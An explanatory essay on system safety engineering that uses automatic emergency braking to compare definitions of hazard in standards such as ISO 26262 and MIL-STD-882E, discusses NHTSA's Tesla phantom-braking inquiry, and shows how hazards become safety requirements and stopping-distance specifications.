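# Hazards, safety requirements and hazard analysis methods, from vehicle collision avoidance to learned components

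## Background: safety engineering and the automatic emergency brake

Safety engineering tries to keep systems from killing or injuring people, destroying property or doing other harm that stakeholders will not accept. It developed around missiles, aircraft, reactors and chemical plants, and carmakers now practise it too. Much of the work happens before there is anything to test. Engineers identify which conditions of the future system would be dangerous, write requirements to prevent them, and search the design for ways those requirements could be violated. Nancy Leveson, who teaches aeronautics at MIT and developed several of the field's newer ideas, writes in *An Introduction to System Safety* (2013) that 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant design decisions are made in these early stages.

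Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a useful example because it is a small system and almost every new car has it. NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, describes it as a set of sensors and subsystems that detect an imminent crash and then apply the brakes if the driver has not, or add force if the driver is braking too gently. A federal standard will require AEB on new light vehicles, along with a version for pedestrians and a collision warning. The Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) contains amendments to the rule. Carmakers were to comply by September 2029. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed giving large carmakers until 2031 because model year 2025 cars had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light during tests, according to its *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency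 Braking Mandate by Two Years*.

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) systems can differ a good deal in how much they slow a car. Twenty carmakers have now fulfilled a voluntary 2016 pledge on AEB. According to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from the insurer-funded research institute IIHS, a system qualified if it cut the car's speed by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A car that slowed from 25 to 15 mph before hitting the obstacle would therefore meet the pledge. Many current systems far exceed that standard, and the federal rule calls for preventing crashes with other vehicles at up to 62 mph.

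### The braking loop and its distances

AEB works as a loop. Cameras, radar and, in some cars, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) scan the road ahead, while other sensors measure the car's own speed. Object-detection software uses the readings to list objects, such as a van or a cyclist, each with a position and a speed. The system then projects the paths of these objects and the car, and estimates whether and when they will meet. If a collision is imminent, the controller sends a brake command, the brakes apply friction, and the car slows. The sensors then measure the new speed and gap, and the loop repeats.

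Sharma, Flores and colleagues (2019) analysed such a control loop for a driverless car in *Safety and Security Analysis of AEB for L4 Autonomous Vehicle Using STPA*. Their brake command ranges from 0 to 100 percent of braking force, and they place a "state estimator" between the sensors and the controller. The controller's only information about the road comes from this estimator, so if the estimate puts a cyclist two metres to the left of her actual position, the controller can calculate correctly and still not brake.

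The same analysis defines several nested distances to the vehicle in front. The warning mark is the outermost, where a collision is still improbable and the system recommends slowing down. This recommendation goes to the vehicle itself in the driverless car, and to the driver as a light and a sound in an ordinary car. The next distance is the normal braking range, where the ordinary brakes begin to slow the car (if there is a driver, this is mostly the driver's job). If that does not open the gap, the car reaches the collision imminent braking distance, and AEB takes over to stop or slow the car before the gap shrinks to the innermost threshold, the minimum safe distance.

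Only the minimum safe distance is a fixed number. The others shift with speed, weather and road surface, and school mechanics gives a feel for how much. If the object ahead holds its speed, the gap at which emergency braking has to start is roughly

$$d = d_{min} + vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $d_{min}$ is the minimum safe distance, $v$ the speed at which the car is closing on the object, $t$ the delay before the brakes bite and $a$ the deceleration they achieve. Take a stationary obstacle and a closing speed of 50 km/h. With a deceleration of 8 m/s², a fair figure for good tyres on dry asphalt, the last term comes to 12 metres. On a wet road that allows only 5 m/s² it comes to 19. At 100 km/h in the dry it is 48. Delay adds to this: at 50 km/h, every fifth of a second spent on detection and calculation costs nearly 3 metres. So an AEB system that takes a wet road for a dry one will brake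 too late although every part of it is in working order. Braking earlier as a precaution has its own price, since the car will then sometimes brake hard for things the driver was about to steer around. NHTSA has asked for evidence on exactly this, the rate of false activations and the danger of unexpected braking.

### System, loss, risk and failure

Engineers give several everyday words narrower meanings. A system is a set of components that together serve some goal. Leveson and Thomas (2018) explicitly treat it as an abstraction in their handbook. An airport is one system to an airline and another to the shops inside it, so the analyst has to say which is meant. A boundary separates the system from its environment, which is everything outside the system that can affect it. Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the boundary around whatever the designers have some control over. In a critique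 of the field's standard definitions, Peter Ladkin (1998) counts snow on an airport runway as part of the system because the manager can have it cleared, but puts the weather in the environment because people can only wait for it to change. For AEB, the sensors, software, brakes and car are inside the boundary, and the cyclist, the rain and the van ahead are outside. The driver is harder to place, but the designers have some influence over the driver through the warning, which is a reason to put the driver inside.

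A system's state is the set of its relevant properties at a given moment, such as speed or brake pressure. A loss is an outcome that stakeholders will not accept, and an accident is an event that causes one. Sharma and colleagues list three accidents for their car: hitting something that can move, hitting something that cannot, and harming passengers without a collision. They include the third because the emergency brake can injure people by braking very hard. A hazard is roughly a system state that leads to a loss if conditions in the environment are bad enough, though engineers have argued over the exact wording.

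Risk combines how bad a loss would be with how likely it is. The airliner certification rules that Ladkin summarises require more severe effects to be less likely. A "major" effect may have a likelihood of up to one in 100,000 per hour, while a catastrophic one must stay below one in a billion. Regulators had in mind a fleet of about 200 aircraft flying 50,000 hours each, or ten million hours in total. Over that time, an event with a likelihood of one in a billion per hour has about a 1 percent chance of happening at least once.

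Ladkin quotes a finer breakdown from a 1995 book by Leveson. It splits likelihood into the chance that the hazard arises, the chance that it then leads to an accident, and the time the system spends exposed. For AEB, these would be how often the car gets too close to something, how often that ends in a crash, and how long the car stays that close. Ladkin used a toy system of three objects to show that these three quantities do not in general combine into the probability of a loss. His example is artificial, and the breakdown is still a decent checklist, but it is not a formula for calculating that probability.

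Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) defines a component's failure as not performing, or being unable to perform, the intended function set by its requirements. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed. They worked as designed, but that was not enough to prevent the collision. By this definition, a component with no requirements, stated or assumed, cannot fail, which matters when nobody knows how to write a component's requirements.

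### Why safety is not reliability

Reliability is the probability that a system or component keeps meeting its requirements for a given time under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents. If the requirements are wrong or incomplete, a system can be reliable but unsafe.

NASA's Mars Polar Lander is the standard example of reliable parts in an unsafe system. The spacecraft used engines to slow its final descent, and its software had to shut them down as soon as it landed. Sensitive sensors in the legs detected touchdown, but they also produced spurious signals when the legs unfolded, well above the ground. These signals were expected, but nobody had included them in the software requirements. Leveson and Thomas suggest this may be because the software was not supposed to be running at that point. The software engineers had started it early to even out the load on the processor.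 On the accepted account of the loss, the software treated a signal from the unfolding legs as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres up. The legs and the software both met their requirements, and making either more reliable would not have prevented the crash.

Air brakes can fail and still stop the vehicle. Air pressure holds the brakes off, so if the line breaks, the pressure escapes and the brakes come on automatically. Engineers call such a design fail-safe.

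An emergency brake has no equally obvious safe state. If it fails with the brakes off, a driver who was counting on it gets no help. If it fails with the brakes on, the car stops abruptly and may be hit from behind. With a driver on board, a reasonable solution is to switch the system off and light a warning lamp, which leaves the car no worse than one built before AEB existed. This doesn't work for a driverless car, which has nobody to hand over to. Whether a failure is safe therefore depends on the rest of the system, which is why Leveson holds that we can speak of a single valve's reliability but not its safety.

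*Engineering a Safer World* concludes that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. This seems right for systems in general, but it is easy to read too much into it. Ladkin points out that reliability and safety are closely linked in aviation, because an aircraft that loses several engines has to come down within a certain radius, whether or not there is an airport in it. He draws a more modest distinction, treating a component's reliability as a safety matter only if the component is critical to safety. The recognition light on an airliner's belly is critical, for example, but the reading lamp over a passenger seat is not.

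### From missiles to software

Engineers learned much of this from missiles. According to Leveson, engineers on the Atlas and Titan programmes of the 1950s were each responsible for the reliability of one component or subsystem, and nobody was responsible for the safety of the whole. Within eighteen months of the Atlas F fleet becoming operational, four of its 71 missiles had blown up in their silos during testing. The air force was used to blaming accidents on pilots, but the missiles had no pilots, and investigators traced a large share of the losses to design, operations and management. The Minuteman missile then became the first weapon with a formal system safety programme. To handle programmes of that complexity, engineers developed fault trees, diagrams that trace an unwanted event back to combinations of causes. NASA adopted much of the approach after the Apollo 1 fire killed three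 astronauts in 1967. Fault trees and the other classic failure-based method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), suit electromechanical equipment, whose parts wear out and break at rates that engineers can measure. Software does not wear out, but it executes what programmers wrote, including any mistakes in the instructions they were given. Leveson therefore regards the older methods as a poor fit for systems full of software, and she developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe commands as well as broken parts. She has a stake in that comparison because STPA is her own method, and she reports that engineers have continued to use the older ones.

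These methods were not designed for learned components, which cars have since acquired. A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. The object detector in an AEB system is often one. Its developers collect many images in which people have marked the pedestrians, cars and cyclists, and an algorithm adjusts the detector's internal numbers until its output matches the marks closely enough. No line in the resulting software defines a pedestrian. Suppose the detector then misses a man in a dark coat at dusk, even though the camera and processor worked and the software ran exactly as trained. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether anyone had specified what the detector must do with dark coats at dusk, and usually no one has specified its behaviour in that much detail. This may partly explain the weak results in low light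 that NHTSA mentions, though its announcement does not separate the effects of detectors, sensors and brakes.

### Three questions about one brake

An engineer who wants the brake to be safe has three different things to find out, and people often mix them up.

1. What state must not occur? The car gets closer to an object ahead than the minimum safe distance. This is a hazard.
2. What must hold to prevent it? AEB commands the required braking force whenever the car is inside the collision imminent braking distance. This is a safety requirement.
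3. How does anyone find out either of these? Analysts start from the collision they want to avoid, work back to the states that could lead to it, and check what happens if the brake command is missing, too weak, late or cut short. This is a hazard analysis method.

The first two answers are slightly reworded from Sharma and colleagues' list, and the third roughly describes how they arrived at it. The first answer would be just as true of a car without a computer, but the second makes sense only once somebody has decided to build an emergency brake.

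## What counts as a hazard

By nearly any engineer's definition, a car that is too close to the object ahead is in a hazardous state. The case is less clear when the object detector misses the man in the dark coat although nothing in the car has broken. Most of the field's standard definitions allow this to count as a hazard, but the older of the two main car standards does not, or not clearly, because it requires a malfunction.

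### Five definitions

Leveson and Thomas wrote their definition for users of STPA. The latest version of the US military's own system safety standard is the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023). The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a supplement to its safety rules, still refers to 882E. ISO/IEC Guide 51 (2014) is guidance for the committees that write safety standards. According to IEEE's reference page *Hazard*, that guide formalised the distinction between a hazard and the risk it generates. IEC 61508 (second edition, 2010), the general standard for electronics that perform safety functions, takes its definition from the guide.

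Carmakers have two standards of their own. ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. LaRue and Ruiz's *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) uses the second edition of that standard, published in 2018. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers systems that can cause harm without any fault.

| Definition | A hazard is | Does it need a malfunction? | The man in the dark coat |
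|---|---|---|---|
| Leveson and Thomas | a system state that leads to a loss in some worst-case environment | No | The hazard is the car getting too close to him. The missed detection is a cause. |
| MIL-STD-882E | a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap | No | The short gap and the missed detection both qualify. |
| Guide 51 and IEC 61508 | a potential source of harm | No | The moving car is the hazard. His being in its path is a "hazardous situation". |
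| ISO 26262 | a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour | Yes | No hazard if the system worked as designed. |
| ISO 21448 | a potential source of harm caused by hazardous behaviour of the vehicle | No | The hazard is the car failing to brake for him. The detector's limits are a cause. |

ISO 26262 restricts hazards to those caused by "malfunctioning behaviour" because it adapts IEC 61508 to cars, and its subject is electronics that go wrong, for example through a short circuit or a programming error. It does not cover how well a fault-free system performs. The boundary is somewhat arguable, because "malfunctioning behaviour" includes departures from the design intent as well as outright failures. The designers of an emergency brake intend it to stop for pedestrians, so failing to detect the man in the road could be called a malfunction. But they also know that no detector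 finds everyone, and if they accepted a certain rate of misses, this miss is arguably part of the design. ISO 21448 makes the argument unnecessary by covering such shortfalls under the name "functional insufficiency". The two standards therefore divide the causes between them, though the danger to the man is the same either way.

The military definition is the loosest. Many conditions could lead to a mishap, including a worn brake hose, an icy road and a short gap, so a team can end up with a list that mixes dangerous states with their causes. Some of this breadth is deliberate. As LaRue and Ruiz note, the military standard covers more types of hazard than ISO 26262, and an army vehicle may carry fuel and ammunition as well as electronics.

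Guide 51's "source of harm" suits a workshop, where the source is a saw blade or a tank of acid and somebody can put a guard around it. On the road, the obvious source is the moving car, which nobody wants to remove. Most of the useful detail then has to be in the description of the hazardous situation, which the guide defines as people, property or the environment being exposed to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas's definition is more convenient for designing a brake because it leads directly to a state that the brake can prevent.

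### The Handbook's criteria

Leveson and Thomas give three criteria for a hazard. The first has two parts, each with its own reason, so in practice there are four things to check.

A hazard must be a state of the whole system. If analysts start with "brake failure", they will look for leaking hydraulic lines and may never ask whether the software misjudged a cyclist's position. If they name the state first and leave its causes for later, they avoid ruling out causes too early. They also avoid assuming that the specification was right. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a crew flying a working aircraft into the ground. Analysts who look only for technical failures may miss this hazard because nothing on board has failed.

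The designers must also have some influence over the state, since the point of listing hazards is to eliminate them or limit their effects. At a nuclear power plant, the hazard is the release of radioactive material, because engineers can control whether that happens. They cannot control the wind, and may have no say over where the nearest city is.

The next criterion is that the state would lead to a loss in some worst-case environment, though not necessarily in every environment. If a chemical plant releases a toxic cloud and the wind carries it away from the town, nobody is hurt, but the release was still a hazard because the wind could have blown toward it. Each hazard on the list refers to the losses it can cause, and stakeholders can rank those losses to help set priorities.

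Finally, a hazard must be a state that should be prevented, which excludes states that a system has to enter to do its job. An aircraft in flight could meet an environment that destroys it, but flight is not a hazard, because the only way to prevent flight is not to build aircraft.

Leveson and Thomas advise that a list should rarely have more than seven to ten hazards, and that none should contain the word "unsafe", because it doesn't specify what makes the condition unsafe. One of their own examples, a vehicle that does not maintain a "safe distance" from obstacles, comes close to breaking the second rule unless the safe distance is defined.

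### Seven candidates

Brake failure is a cause of a hazard, because it describes one part of the car. The hazard it can cause is the car being too close to something, which a late command or a wet road can also cause even when the brakes work perfectly.

A carmaker cannot thaw an icy road, but the car can slow down, so the hazard would be "the car is travelling faster than its grip allows" rather than the ice itself. Ladkin observes that in everyday speech a driver would call a pothole a hazard, or a football bouncing into the road with a child running after it. He thinks it matters little whether the word refers to the road or to the car, as long as designers consider both.

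A car moving at speed meets every criterion for a hazard except the last. It is a state of the whole system, the designers influence it, and it can lead to a loss, but a car has to move to serve its purpose. A car moving too fast to stop within its sensors' range meets every criterion.

A car being too close to an obstacle meets all the criteria for a hazard, but the wording matters. Sharma and colleagues set the threshold at the minimum safe distance, a fixed number of metres. If that number is 2, a car doing 100 km/h with a stationary van 20 metres ahead is not yet in the hazardous state, even though it needs about 48 metres to stop on dry asphalt and will crash unless it can steer around the van. It would be better to define the hazard as a gap shorter than the car's stopping distance. Leveson and Thomas's definition supports this wording, because that state leads to a loss when the obstacle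 is stationary.

A collision is the event that causes the loss. By then it is too late to prevent the hazard, but a system can still reduce the harm, for example by braking to lower the impact speed.

When the camera misses a pedestrian, the miss is again a possible cause of a hazard, this time in the detector. It has no effect on the car's motion if the pedestrian stays on the pavement, and a driver who sees him can still brake. If he steps into the road and the driver doesn't brake, the car ends up too close to him, which is already on the list of hazards.

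Hard braking on an empty road is a less obvious hazard. It is a state of the whole car, the designers control it, and nobody wants it. If the road is literally empty, there is nobody to hit the car, but the worst-case environment has a lorry close behind. The braking could also cause Sharma and colleagues' third accident, harm to passengers without a collision. It therefore counts as a hazard, provided "empty" means that there is nothing ahead to brake for. The same braking would be right if a child were standing in the road, so a system's state has to include its relation to things outside it.

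### Objections to the definition

Ladkin has argued that the worst-case clause makes the definition too broad. In his later chapter *Definitions and Terminology*, he considers a definition very like Leveson and Thomas's and points out that it would make a routine airline flight a hazard, because a strong enough storm would make any aircraft lose control and such storms do occur. Leveson and Thomas can reply that flight is not a state to prevent, which is convincing because nobody disputes that aircraft should fly. The reply is less helpful for a car doing 50 km/h past a school as the children come out, because the definition doesn't determine whether that is normal operation or a state to prevent. People have to decide how much delay they will accept to keep the children safer, and then write the hazard accordingly.

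Ladkin prefers to define a hazard as anything about the system or its environment that substantially raises risk without making an accident certain. Under this definition, routine flight is not a hazard, at least when compared with other flights, and an icy road is an "environmental hazard". But an analyst needs a baseline and some estimate of risk before listing the hazards, and early in a design there is often no such estimate. Leveson and Thomas's definition therefore seems more practical to start with, even though its last criterion leaves a good deal to judgment.

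The clause can also make the definition too narrow. Ladkin's toy system of three objects has an accident in about 30 percent of runs, and in roughly four-fifths of those it never passes through a hazard. He was using Leveson's 1995 definition, under which a hazard leads "inevitably" to an accident once the environment is bad enough. No environment makes the accident inevitable from the toy system's starting state, because the system itself must take one more step, and that step is the accident. On roads, a hazardous state usually comes before the collision, but it can be brief. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van may cut the gap from 50 metres to 3 almost at once, but at 3 metres the car is in the hazardous state and has not yet hit anyone. There may be too little time left for braking to help, so analysts should also look at earlier states, such as driving fast past parked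 vans.

Another complaint is that what counts as a hazard depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. Leveson made this point in the 1995 text that Ladkin quotes. For a carmaker, an icy road is part of the environment, but a highway authority can salt the road, so for the authority untreated ice is a hazard. Similarly, a supplier whose whole system is the brake can properly list "the brake applies less force than commanded" as a hazard, while the carmaker lists it as a cause. This is tolerable, even useful, because each organisation lists the states it can do something about. The danger is that two organisations each put the same problem outside their own boundary. A detector supplier may assume that the carmaker will limit the car's speed at dusk, while the carmaker assumes that the detector works at dusk. Writing the boundaries down gives someone a chance to notice such a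 gap, but does not prevent it.

Describing a hazard as a state also leaves out how likely it is. "The car brakes hard with nothing ahead" could happen daily or once in the life of a fleet. Leveson's 1995 text addresses this by attaching a severity and a likelihood to each hazard. Analysts do rate hazards, but only after listing them, because a team that drops a state that sounds unlikely never looks for the causes that might make it common.

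Some engineers would include likelihood in the definition, making a hazard a state that raises the chance of an accident to an unacceptable level. Ladkin thinks this gains nothing. A car that is already too close to stop depends on the van ahead moving away to avoid a collision, while a car closing fast on a queue can still brake. A likelihood threshold could classify both situations as hazards, but designers would still have to distinguish them, because they need to keep cars out of the first and interrupt the second before it becomes the first.

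### Needless braking and the Tesla inquiry

In February 2022 the US regulator NHTSA opened an inquiry into a case of this kind. Drivers of Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022 had complained of "phantom braking", sudden slowing at highway speed for no visible reason. The opening notice from NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, *ODI Resume* (2022), gives 354 complaints and an estimated 416,000 cars. The closing notice, *ODI Resume* (2026), gives 314 complaints at the time of opening and 695,000 cars. NHTSA announced the closure on 2 July 2026, and Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) rounded the 314 complaints to 300. Reports had fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first part of 2026.

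The braking happened while drivers were using Tesla's cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving. NHTSA describes it as "separate and distinct" from AEB, which is always on and warns the driver when it acts. Which system braked makes little difference to whether the braking counts as a hazard, since a driver behind has to cope with the same sudden slowing.

Typical complaints described a loss of 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds. That is a deceleration of between about 1.5 m/s², which is ordinary braking, and nearly 9 m/s², which is as hard as an emergency stop. Suppose a car loses 20 mph in one second and then holds its new speed, while the driver behind takes a second and a half to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². The gap between them shrinks by about 14 metres. A driver who was 10 metres behind hits the car, while one keeping the usual two-second gap at 70 mph has more than 60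 metres and is in no danger.

NHTSA closed the inquiry partly because it had identified no collisions. The cars stayed in their lanes and did not come to a complete stop, and drivers typically overrode the braking with the accelerator. The slowing had not closed the gap to following vehicles enough to cause a crash. Tesla had also released software updates in February and March 2022 to address the problem, and reports had dropped. NHTSA concluded that there was "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but added that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect.

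Nearly all of these are reasons to consider the risk low. "Low hazard" makes sense only if hazard is a quantity, as it often is in ordinary English, but under Leveson and Thomas's definition a state either is a hazard or is not. The remark about following vehicles comes closest to denying that there was a hazard, but it describes what happened in the reported cases and does not rule out a crash when a vehicle follows more closely.

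The evidence of low risk is fairly good. The closing notice lists no crashes among about 25,900 distinct incidents, most of them from Tesla's records. If those incidents are representative and any crash would have come to light, we can be 95 percent confident that the chance of a crash is less than about 1 in 8,600 per incident. The fall in reports is weaker evidence. NHTSA noticed that complaints coincided with publicity, including a recall and the opening of the inquiry, so some of the later decline may have occurred because drivers stopped reporting incidents.

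Other inquiries suggest that needless braking sometimes happens in conditions where it leads to a crash, which makes it hard to dismiss as merely a nuisance. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) concerns needless AEB activation in about 295,000 Honda Insight and Passport cars, with 475 reports, three of which allege a crash. In a larger case, covering the Honda CR-V and Accord, NHTSA counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may be related. These are allegations, and the Honda systems differ from Tesla's, so the figures are weak evidence of how dangerous the Teslas were.

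Under ISO 26262, needless braking is a hazard only if a malfunction causes it. In October 2021 Tesla recalled 11,704 cars over false AEB activations. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2021) traces them to a software update that interrupted communication between two chips as one of them woke from a low-power state. The neural networks that process the video then ran inconsistently and produced false readings of other vehicles' speed, and the car could brake in response. Tesla knew of no crashes but recognised that a following vehicle might hit the car from behind. The braking clearly resulted from a malfunction, so it fits the ISO 26262 definition.

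The later phantom braking is harder to classify. Many drivers reported it in sunshine, with shadows on the road, and NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data matched the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. This is consistent with a system that had no broken part but misread shadows, although NHTSA did not establish a cause. Many owners in the Honda cases said dealers had told them the braking was normal operation. If the dealers were right, an analyst working only from ISO 26262 could decide that the braking was not a hazard. It would still be one under Leveson and Thomas's definition, because it is a state that can cause a crash and that nobody wants the car to be in.

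## What a safety requirement is and how it follows from a hazard

Engineers turn a hazard into a safety requirement by inverting it. The hazard "the car gets too close to an obstacle" becomes the requirement "the car must keep a safe distance from obstacles", and "the car brakes hard with nothing ahead" becomes "the car must not brake hard unless there is something to brake for". Leveson and Thomas call the result a safety constraint and attach to each one a reference to the hazard it prevents. If an engineer years later is considering relaxing a half-second limit on the brake's response, she can trace these references back to the injuries the limit is meant to prevent.

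A constraint that simply inverts a hazard may be impossible to meet, as when a pedestrian steps out 3 metres in front of a moving car. Leveson and Thomas use a second form of constraint for such cases, which starts from "if the hazard occurs" and states what must then happen to prevent or reduce the loss. For the car, it might be "if the gap is too short to stop in, the car must detect this and hit the obstacle as slowly as possible". Braking at 8 m/s² over 6 metres slows a car from 50 to 35 km/h, which halves the energy of the impact. For needless braking, the second form might be that the driver must be able to cancel the braking by pressing the accelerator, as drivers typically did in the Tesla cases.

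### Leaving the solution open

Neither form should name a solution. For aircraft that have come too close to each other, Leveson and Thomas require a way to detect this and a way to prevent a collision. They do not require a collision avoidance system, because choosing one so early can hide better options. The requirement "the car must have a radar with a range of 95 metres" rules out both cameras and driving slowly enough that a shorter range would do. A car could also meet this requirement and still crash if the radar detected the van but the software ignored the signal.

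The US standard for AEB, FMVSS 127, does specify a solution. According to eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the government's online copy of the rule, its purpose is to reduce deaths and injuries in crashes where drivers brake too little or not at all. But the rule requires a system that applies the car's ordinary brakes, so a car that avoided every obstacle by swerving would not comply. It also prescribes details of the warning, including a steady red symbol and a sound of at least 800 Hz that pulses 6 to 12 times a second. However, it lets the carmaker choose between camera, radar and lidar.

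This seems reasonable for a regulator. Leveson and Thomas's advice applies at the start of a design, when the choice is still open, whereas carmakers had settled on automatic braking years before the rule. A regulator also needs something it can test the same way on every car, and a uniform warning probably helps people driving an unfamiliar car.

### From the whole car to its parts

An instruction to keep a safe distance is too general for a brake supplier to implement, so engineers break it down into more specific requirements. ISO 26262 defines three levels. A safety goal applies to the whole vehicle, a functional safety requirement states what has to happen without choosing the hardware, and a technical safety requirement assigns a task to particular hardware or software. Each safety goal also has an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which indicates how rigorously engineers must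 meet it. The standard uses the three levels of requirement for hazards caused by malfunctions, but they work for other hazards too.

| Level | Example for the emergency brake |
|---|---|
| Safety goal | The car does not get closer to an object ahead than the distance it needs to stop. |
| Functional requirement | Whenever the car is inside the collision imminent braking distance, AEB commands the deceleration needed to stop in time. |
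| Technical requirement, sensing | The detection software reports a stationary car in the lane within 0.2 seconds of its coming into range. |
| Technical requirement, control | The controller sends the brake command within 0.1 seconds of that report. |
| Technical requirement, brakes | The brakes reach the commanded deceleration within 0.2 seconds and hold it until the car stops or AEB cancels the command. |

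The functional requirement combines two constraints from Sharma and colleagues. AEB must send a brake command inside that distance, and the command must be strong enough. The second constraint is needed because a system that applied a tenth of the necessary force would satisfy the first. To derive technical requirements, Sharma and colleagues asked why the command might be missing or weak. One possible cause was that the software predicted an object's path wrongly, so that the object came closer to the car than the controller expected. They then compared the resulting requirements with the design of an existing driverless car and listed what it lacked.

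The times in the table are illustrative, but whatever times engineers choose must add up to the total, here half a second. Lower-level requirements are easier to check. A supplier can measure on a test rig whether the brakes respond in 0.2 seconds, without knowing anything about pedestrians. But this test doesn't check whether the engineers divided the half second correctly. If messages between the three parts take another tenth of a second that nobody counted, every supplier can meet its requirement and a car at 100 km/h will still start braking almost 3 metres late.

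### The world and the machine

A safe distance exists on the road, which the AEB computer cannot access directly. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) addresses this problem for software in general. It defines a requirement as a relationship that people want in the world outside the machine, and a specification as a description of how the machine behaves at its boundary with that world. To derive a specification from a requirement, designers need facts about the world that are true whatever the machine does.

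Their example is a turnstile at a zoo where nobody should enter without paying. The software can detect a coin and a push on the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier, but it cannot detect a visitor entering. The designers can rely on two facts: nobody enters without first pushing the barrier, and nobody can push a locked barrier. The software therefore only has to count coins and pushes and keep the barrier locked whenever the two counts are equal. If a child climbs over the barrier, the first fact is no longer true, and the child enters without paying even though the software has met its specification.

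The zoo also wants all paying visitors to get in. Jackson and Zave point out that no software can guarantee this, since a queue or a police cordon may be in the way, so they weaken the requirement to say that the machine must not prevent any of them from entering. A carmaker has to weaken "keep a safe distance" in a similar way, because other people can step or drive into the gap.

Jackson and Zave also have rules for what a specification may contain, and "keep a safe distance" breaks all of them. A specification may mention only what the machine shares with the world, but the AEB computer has only a sensor's reading of the gap. It may constrain only what the machine controls, which excludes the van ahead. It may depend only on the present and the past, so "brake if the car is going to hit the van" is not a specification either. A version that follows the rules would be "when the estimated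 gap is shorter than a distance calculated from the measured speed, send the brake command". A programmer can implement that, but it no longer refers to the true gap.

*From Failure to Alignment* (2026), a paper on requirements for machine learning systems, uses a standard formula for the relationship:

$$D, S \models R$$

Here $D$ stands for the assumptions about the world, $S$ for the specification and $R$ for the requirement, and $\models$ means that if everything on the left is true, the right must be true. If the assumptions are false, the formula does not guarantee that the requirement holds, however well the machine meets its specification. Zave writes on her website that for requirements the environment is "the only thing" that matters. This is almost literally true for safety, because the people who get hurt are in the environment or the car, not in the computer.

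### When an assumption is false

Leveson and Thomas describe an accident of this kind involving an aircraft's thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust to slow the aircraft after it lands. Deploying them in the air is dangerous, so the software blocked them until it detected that the aircraft had landed. It could not sense the ground directly, so it relied on signs including weight on the wheels and wheel speed. On a very wet runway the wheels aquaplaned, and some of those signs were missing although the aircraft had landed. The software kept the reversers locked, as its specification required, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway into a small hill.

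In a similar accident in Moscow in 2012, a Tupolev touched down softly in a crosswind, and the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. The pilots expected the thrust reversers to deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The engines were still pushing forwards, so the aircraft sped up and hit a highway embankment. The crew relied on an assumption also built into the software, that an aircraft on the runway has weight on its wheels.

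Some false assumptions are easier to foresee. Leveson and Thomas also mention a rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The company presumably assumed that only a thief would move a car that way. But car ferries carry cars with their engines off on every crossing, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived to remove the disabled cars from the decks.

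Writing assumptions down is therefore useful, but somebody also has to make sure they stay true. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) borrows an example from the requirements researcher Axel van Lamsweerde, in which software controls the doors of a train. The requirement on the train holds only if the software does what is required of it, the sensor and the door mechanism behave as assumed, and a fact about trains is true. Van Lamsweerde generally treats assumptions as demands on some part of the environment, while Jackson and Zave treat them as descriptions of it. His view is more useful for a brake, because "the tyres have enough tread" becomes a task for the owner and the garage, and an engineer can ask whether they are likely to carry it out.

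If they are not, the designers can add a requirement for what happens when the assumption fails. Sharma and colleagues exclude worn tyres, badly maintained sensors and manufacturing defects from their analysis, and count their assumptions as part of the remaining risk. FMVSS 127 is stricter about dirty sensors. Its tests use clean ones, but according to the eCFR text a car must also detect when an obstructed sensor has degraded its performance, and show a warning light so the driver knows not to rely on automatic braking.

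### How far ahead the car must see

The safety goal in the table refers to the distance a car needs to stop. Excluding any margin in front of the obstacle, this is the distance covered during the delay before braking plus the braking distance, $vt + v^2/2a$. At 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second, a car travels 13.9 metres during a half-second delay. Braking at 8 m/s² on a dry road takes another 48.2 metres, for a total of about 62 metres. On a wet road that allows only 5 m/s², braking takes 77.2 metres and the total is about 91 metres.

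If the carmaker wants the car to stop 2 metres short of the obstacle on a wet road, the sensors must detect the obstacle at 93 metres. With the distance rounded up, the requirement could be: "At 100 km/h, the detection software shall report a stationary car in the lane ahead at a distance of at least 95 metres." A supplier can test this, but its connection to safety depends on several assumptions.

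The most important condition is grip. On ice that allows 1.5 m/s², the stopping distance would be about 270 metres, which is more than a carmaker could reasonably demand, so the car has to go slower. The road must also be roughly level, because a 6 percent downhill slope adds about 10 metres to the wet-road figure. The object must be stationary or moving away, since an oncoming car closes the gap much faster. No bend, hill or parked van can block the view over the 95 metres. The car must measure its own speed correctly, and the half-second delay must cover everything from the object coming into range to the brakes reaching full force. Finally, the software must recognise the object as soon as it comes into range, and nobody can assume that a detector trained on examples will do so.

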